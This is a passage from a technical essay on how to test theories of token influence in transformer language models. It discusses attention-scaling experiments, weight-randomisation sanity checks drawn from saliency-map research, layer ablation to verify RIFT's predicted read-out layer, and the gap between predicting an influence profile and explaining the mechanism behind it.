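| falcon-rw-7b | +5.99 | +0.17 | −0.48 to 0.83 |
| qwen2.5-7b | +5.30 | +2.21 | 1.07 to 3.41 |
| qwen3-8b-base | +7.02 | +2.28 | 1.32 to 3.30 |
| smollm3-3b-base | +9.55 | +0.91 | 0.03 to 1.98 |

The measured changes are between 3% and 42% of the predicted ones. The theory also did not predict which of the six models would change most. The Spearman correlation between predicted and measured changes across the models is −0.09. Six models are too few to estimate this correlation well, but there is no sign that the theory captures the differences between them.

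Herasimchyk and colleagues suggest that the changes were smaller than predicted because scaling attention in one layer alters the states that later layers read, which alters those layers' attention too. The prediction omits this effect because it uses the original attention matrices. Measuring the matrices again in the altered model would test the explanation. If rollout with the new matrices predicted the sizes of the changes correctly, the explanation would be correct. If it didn't, the theory would be missing something else, perhaps the effect of the feed-forward layers, which it does not model.

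The count of 24 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 24 directions are not independent. Influence gained at one end of the text must be lost elsewhere, and raising β should do the opposite of lowering it. If each direction were an independent coin toss, the chance of getting all of them right would be about 1 in 17 million. If each model counts as only one independent result, the chance is 1 in 64. That is still reasonable evidence, and the changes to the models were mild enough to be informative about normal operation, since the altered models kept their original top prediction on 83% to 94% of prompts.

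The test rules out a fixed recency rule, a flat profile, and a profile borrowed from another model as full accounts of influence in these models, because all three predict no change. It also counts against the attention-only rollout of Wu and colleagues, which has no residual connection, so multiplying attention's output leaves the predicted shares unchanged.

However, any account in which attention moves influence towards the start and residual connections keep it near the end would predict the same 24 directions. Chowdhury's formula, which assumes completely even attention, is one example. With 24 layers, lowering w from 0.10 to 0.08 moves the mean position of its predicted influence from 0.29 to 0.38 of the way through the text. The three invented models would also pass, because lowering w by a fifth raises the last phrase's influence from 0.78 to 0.82 in the attention-decay and learned-habit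 models, and from 0.85 to 0.88 in the residual-retention model. The test therefore supports the general roles of attention and residual connections, but not the particular attention matrices in Herasimchyk and colleagues' theory.

### Moving the same words

Rahimi and colleagues have already moved the same words through every position of a window and scrambled the text. The average profile hardly changed after scrambling. This is evidence against the kind of learned habit in the invented example, because scrambled text has few intact phrases for a model to recognise. But a habit of reading the last few positions, whatever they contain, would survive scrambling.

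GPT-2 and GPT-Neo add a learned vector for each position, while Phi-2 and Llama-3 use rotary encoding. Recency grew with depth in all four models, which is some evidence that it does not depend on one particular position encoding. The experiment can't distinguish attention decay from residual retention, because both would favour the last positions regardless of which words were there.

A researcher could use Rahimi and colleagues' windows to test a theory's predictions, although their own paper does not. The theory would have to predict how the influence of one word changes as it moves, including the stronger recency effect for function words. Herasimchyk and colleagues' rollout for ALiBi models could not predict this difference between function words and other words, because it ignores the words.

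### Randomising the weights

Researchers who study image classifiers faced a similar problem with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly matter for a classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared a trained network's maps with those it produced after they replaced its learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. If a map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network has learned.

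Adebayo and colleagues found that randomizing a model's weights changed the saliency maps from plain gradients and GradCAM, but barely changed those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses only the image, can produce a picture much like a saliency map. Similarly, a positional baseline for token influence can look convincing without using the model.

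The result of comparing the maps could depend on whether the signs of the scores were kept. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were kept, it fell to zero almost as soon as the model's top layers were randomised. Most measures of token influence also ignore signs, so a rank correlation might miss a similar change.

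Later papers found limits to what the test can show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these tasks, so its earlier failure depended partly on the task. The paper still accepts the basic idea that an explanation of a model should depend on the model.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes a more serious problem with the randomisation test. A method that produces random noise passes easily, because its maps are always different. Guided Backpropagation does badly on the test, yet it predicts the effect of covering parts of an image better than plain gradients do. The paper also reports that randomising a single layer of ResNet-34, an image network with residual connections, left many of the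 network's outputs similar, in which case an accurate explanation should stay similar too. Transformers also have residual connections around every layer, so the same caution applies to them.

For token influence, the experimenter would randomise the weights, then recalculate both the theory's prediction and the measured influence. The expected result depends on the theory. A theory that attributes the profile to architecture should still match measured influence, as Chowdhury's does with a correlation of 0.99 in an untrained network. Chowdhury also found the U-shape in untrained versions of GPT-2 Small and Medium. A theory of how a trained model finds an answer should make different predictions when the weights are random. Herasimchyk and colleagues tested only pretrained models, and Jin and colleagues used their four main models as released, so neither theory has been tested this way. Both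 theories take their inputs from the model, so their predictions would probably change, but we don't know whether they would still match measured influence.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing results with a randomised network as well as with chance. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In the paper's example, a simple classifier could use the internal states of a randomly initialised BERT to predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper also suggests milder comparisons, such as randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained version of the model. These would help show whether a theory's agreement with measured influence comes from the architecture, one part of the network or a particular stage of training.

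### Replacing attention weights with constants

The structural null of Jin and colleagues puts constants into the theory's graph and leaves the model unchanged. Herasimchyk and colleagues also change only the theory when they leave the words out of ALiBi attention. These substitutions show which inputs the prediction needs, but not what the model needs, because the measured influence still comes from a model that uses its own attention weights.

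An experimenter could test this by replacing the attention weights, for instance with their average over many texts, and measuring influence again. If the average profile stayed the same, it would not depend on how attention responds to particular words. The within-prompt ranking should change much more, because the model could no longer direct attention to the relevant record. Neither group ran this experiment. Replacing the weights is much more disruptive than multiplying attention by 0.8, and if the model stopped producing sensible predictions, the new measurements would be poor evidence of how it normally works.

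### Disabling the layer that a theory names

RIFT's best route specifies the layer in which information jumps to the output position, which a positional rule can't do. On synthetic tasks, Jin and colleagues found that the jump from the answer token was concentrated in one layer in each of the three Qwen3 models. This was layer 20 of 28 in the two 1.7B models and layer 25 of 36 in the 4B model. The jump occurred in that layer in 87% of 320 prompts, and within one layer of it in 99%. The jump was less concentrated in Llama, where the most common layer, 16 of 28, accounted for 51% of the prompts. On the Wikipedia questions, the median layer was 20.5 for Qwen3 and 19 for Llama.

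Jin and colleagues describe this as a candidate read-out layer and say they have not verified it causally. The regular pattern could be misleading because RIFT chooses the jump mainly by attention weight, and a large weight may carry little information if the value vector is short, as with attention sinks.

A direct test would block the output position from reading the answer token in layer 20 and change nothing else. For comparison, the same connection could be blocked in other layers, or the output position could be blocked from reading an irrelevant token in layer 20. If layer 20 is the read-out layer, blocking the answer token there should reduce the model's preference for the right answer far more than the other changes do. Disabling the whole layer would be less informative because it could damage many other computations.

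The experimenter can also use RIFT to estimate how large the effect should be. Suppose the output position gives the answer token an attention weight of 0.2 in layer 20 and at most 0.05 in any other layer. Blocking the connection in layer 20 raises the resistance of the jump from 10 to 40. If each of the other 27 steps has a resistance of about 1.5, the total resistance rises from about 50 to 80 and the token's score falls by more than a third. The experimenter could then check across prompts whether larger predicted falls go with larger measured effects.

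A small effect from blocking the connection in layer 20 would be hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* emphasises that neural networks often have several pathways that can produce the same behaviour, so blocking one may change little because another takes over. For example, layer 20 could normally supply the answer even if layer 21 can supply it when layer 20 is blocked. Blocking the connection in neighbouring layers together would help to detect this, as would leaving it open in layer 20 and blocking it in every other layer. If the model still answers correctly in the second experiment, layer 20 is sufficient, even if it isn't necessary.

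### Prediction without a mechanism

A theory doesn't have to describe the mechanism to be useful. Someone who wants to know which facts in a retrieved document affected an answer needs a quick and accurate ranking, regardless of why it works.

RIFT may predict how tokens rank by influence without describing the mechanism that produces the ranking. Jin and colleagues point out that if attention stayed fixed, influence would equal rollout's sum over all routes, yet the single best route predicts measured influence much better. They suggest that the relevant content travels through a few strong routes, but call this "a hypothesis, not a proof". A transformer doesn't add up resistances, so the formula is probably best understood as a convenient way to find tokens with one strong connection to the output.

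*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model built to answer a chosen set of questions about the network. A theory can be good at identifying which tokens matter in a prompt but bad at predicting what happens if attention becomes weaker. On this view, claiming that a theory has found the mechanism means claiming that it can answer a wide range of questions about changes to the network, while a claim about prediction can be much narrower.

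The evidence a theory needs depends on the claim made for it. A tool that ranks tokens only needs to predict measured influence in new prompts like those people will use it on, and to do so better than position, word frequency and other simple rules. RIFT has passed part of this test on short retrieval prompts, but it wasn't compared with word frequency. Randomising weights or disabling layers could help to explain why RIFT succeeds, but a user wouldn't need those results.

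If a theory can use a few measurements from each layer to predict a model's average profile, meaning how strongly it favours each part of a text, that is a real scientific result even if the theory leaves out most of the model. Adebayo and colleagues similarly allow that explanations that ignore the learned weights may still contain information about the architecture. But the theory has to work on architectures other than those used to develop it. Otherwise, its formula may just have been chosen to fit those models.

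Herasimchyk and colleagues' results on longer texts are partly encouraging. With 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text, their predictions for the five RoPE models were 0.04 to 0.12 from measured influence, compared with 0.55 to 0.74 for rollout with w = 0.5. The advantage was much smaller for three of the ALiBi models, such as bloom-7b1, where the distances were 0.14 for the theory and 0.15 for rollout. These tests used the same ten models as the earlier ones, so they don't show whether the theory works for other designs.

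Models with sliding-window layers, which can read only a fixed number of recent tokens, would be a good test. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) examines models that combine such layers with global layers that have no position encoding. The internal states of nearby tokens are more alike than those of distant tokens, and this difference grows smoothly with depth and changes with the window size, which ranged from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The paper measures similarity between states rather than token influence, and it cautions that it cannot fully isolate the causal role of these similarities. But a theory of influence profiles could predict the effect of each window size before anyone measures it, and there is no reason to expect a rule fitted to ordinary transformers to get the differences right.

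To show that a theory has found the mechanism, we need evidence from changing the part of the model that the theory identifies as the mechanism. The theory should predict both the direction and size of the effect, and at least one plausible rival should predict something different. The attention-scaling test meets the first requirement because it directly changes the balance between attention and residual connections. It does not meet the requirement on size, and it rules out only rivals that predict no change. A stricter test would scale attention in a few layers at a time. Rollout with measured attention and rollout with even attention should then differ in which layers they predict matter most, so the results could favour one over the other.
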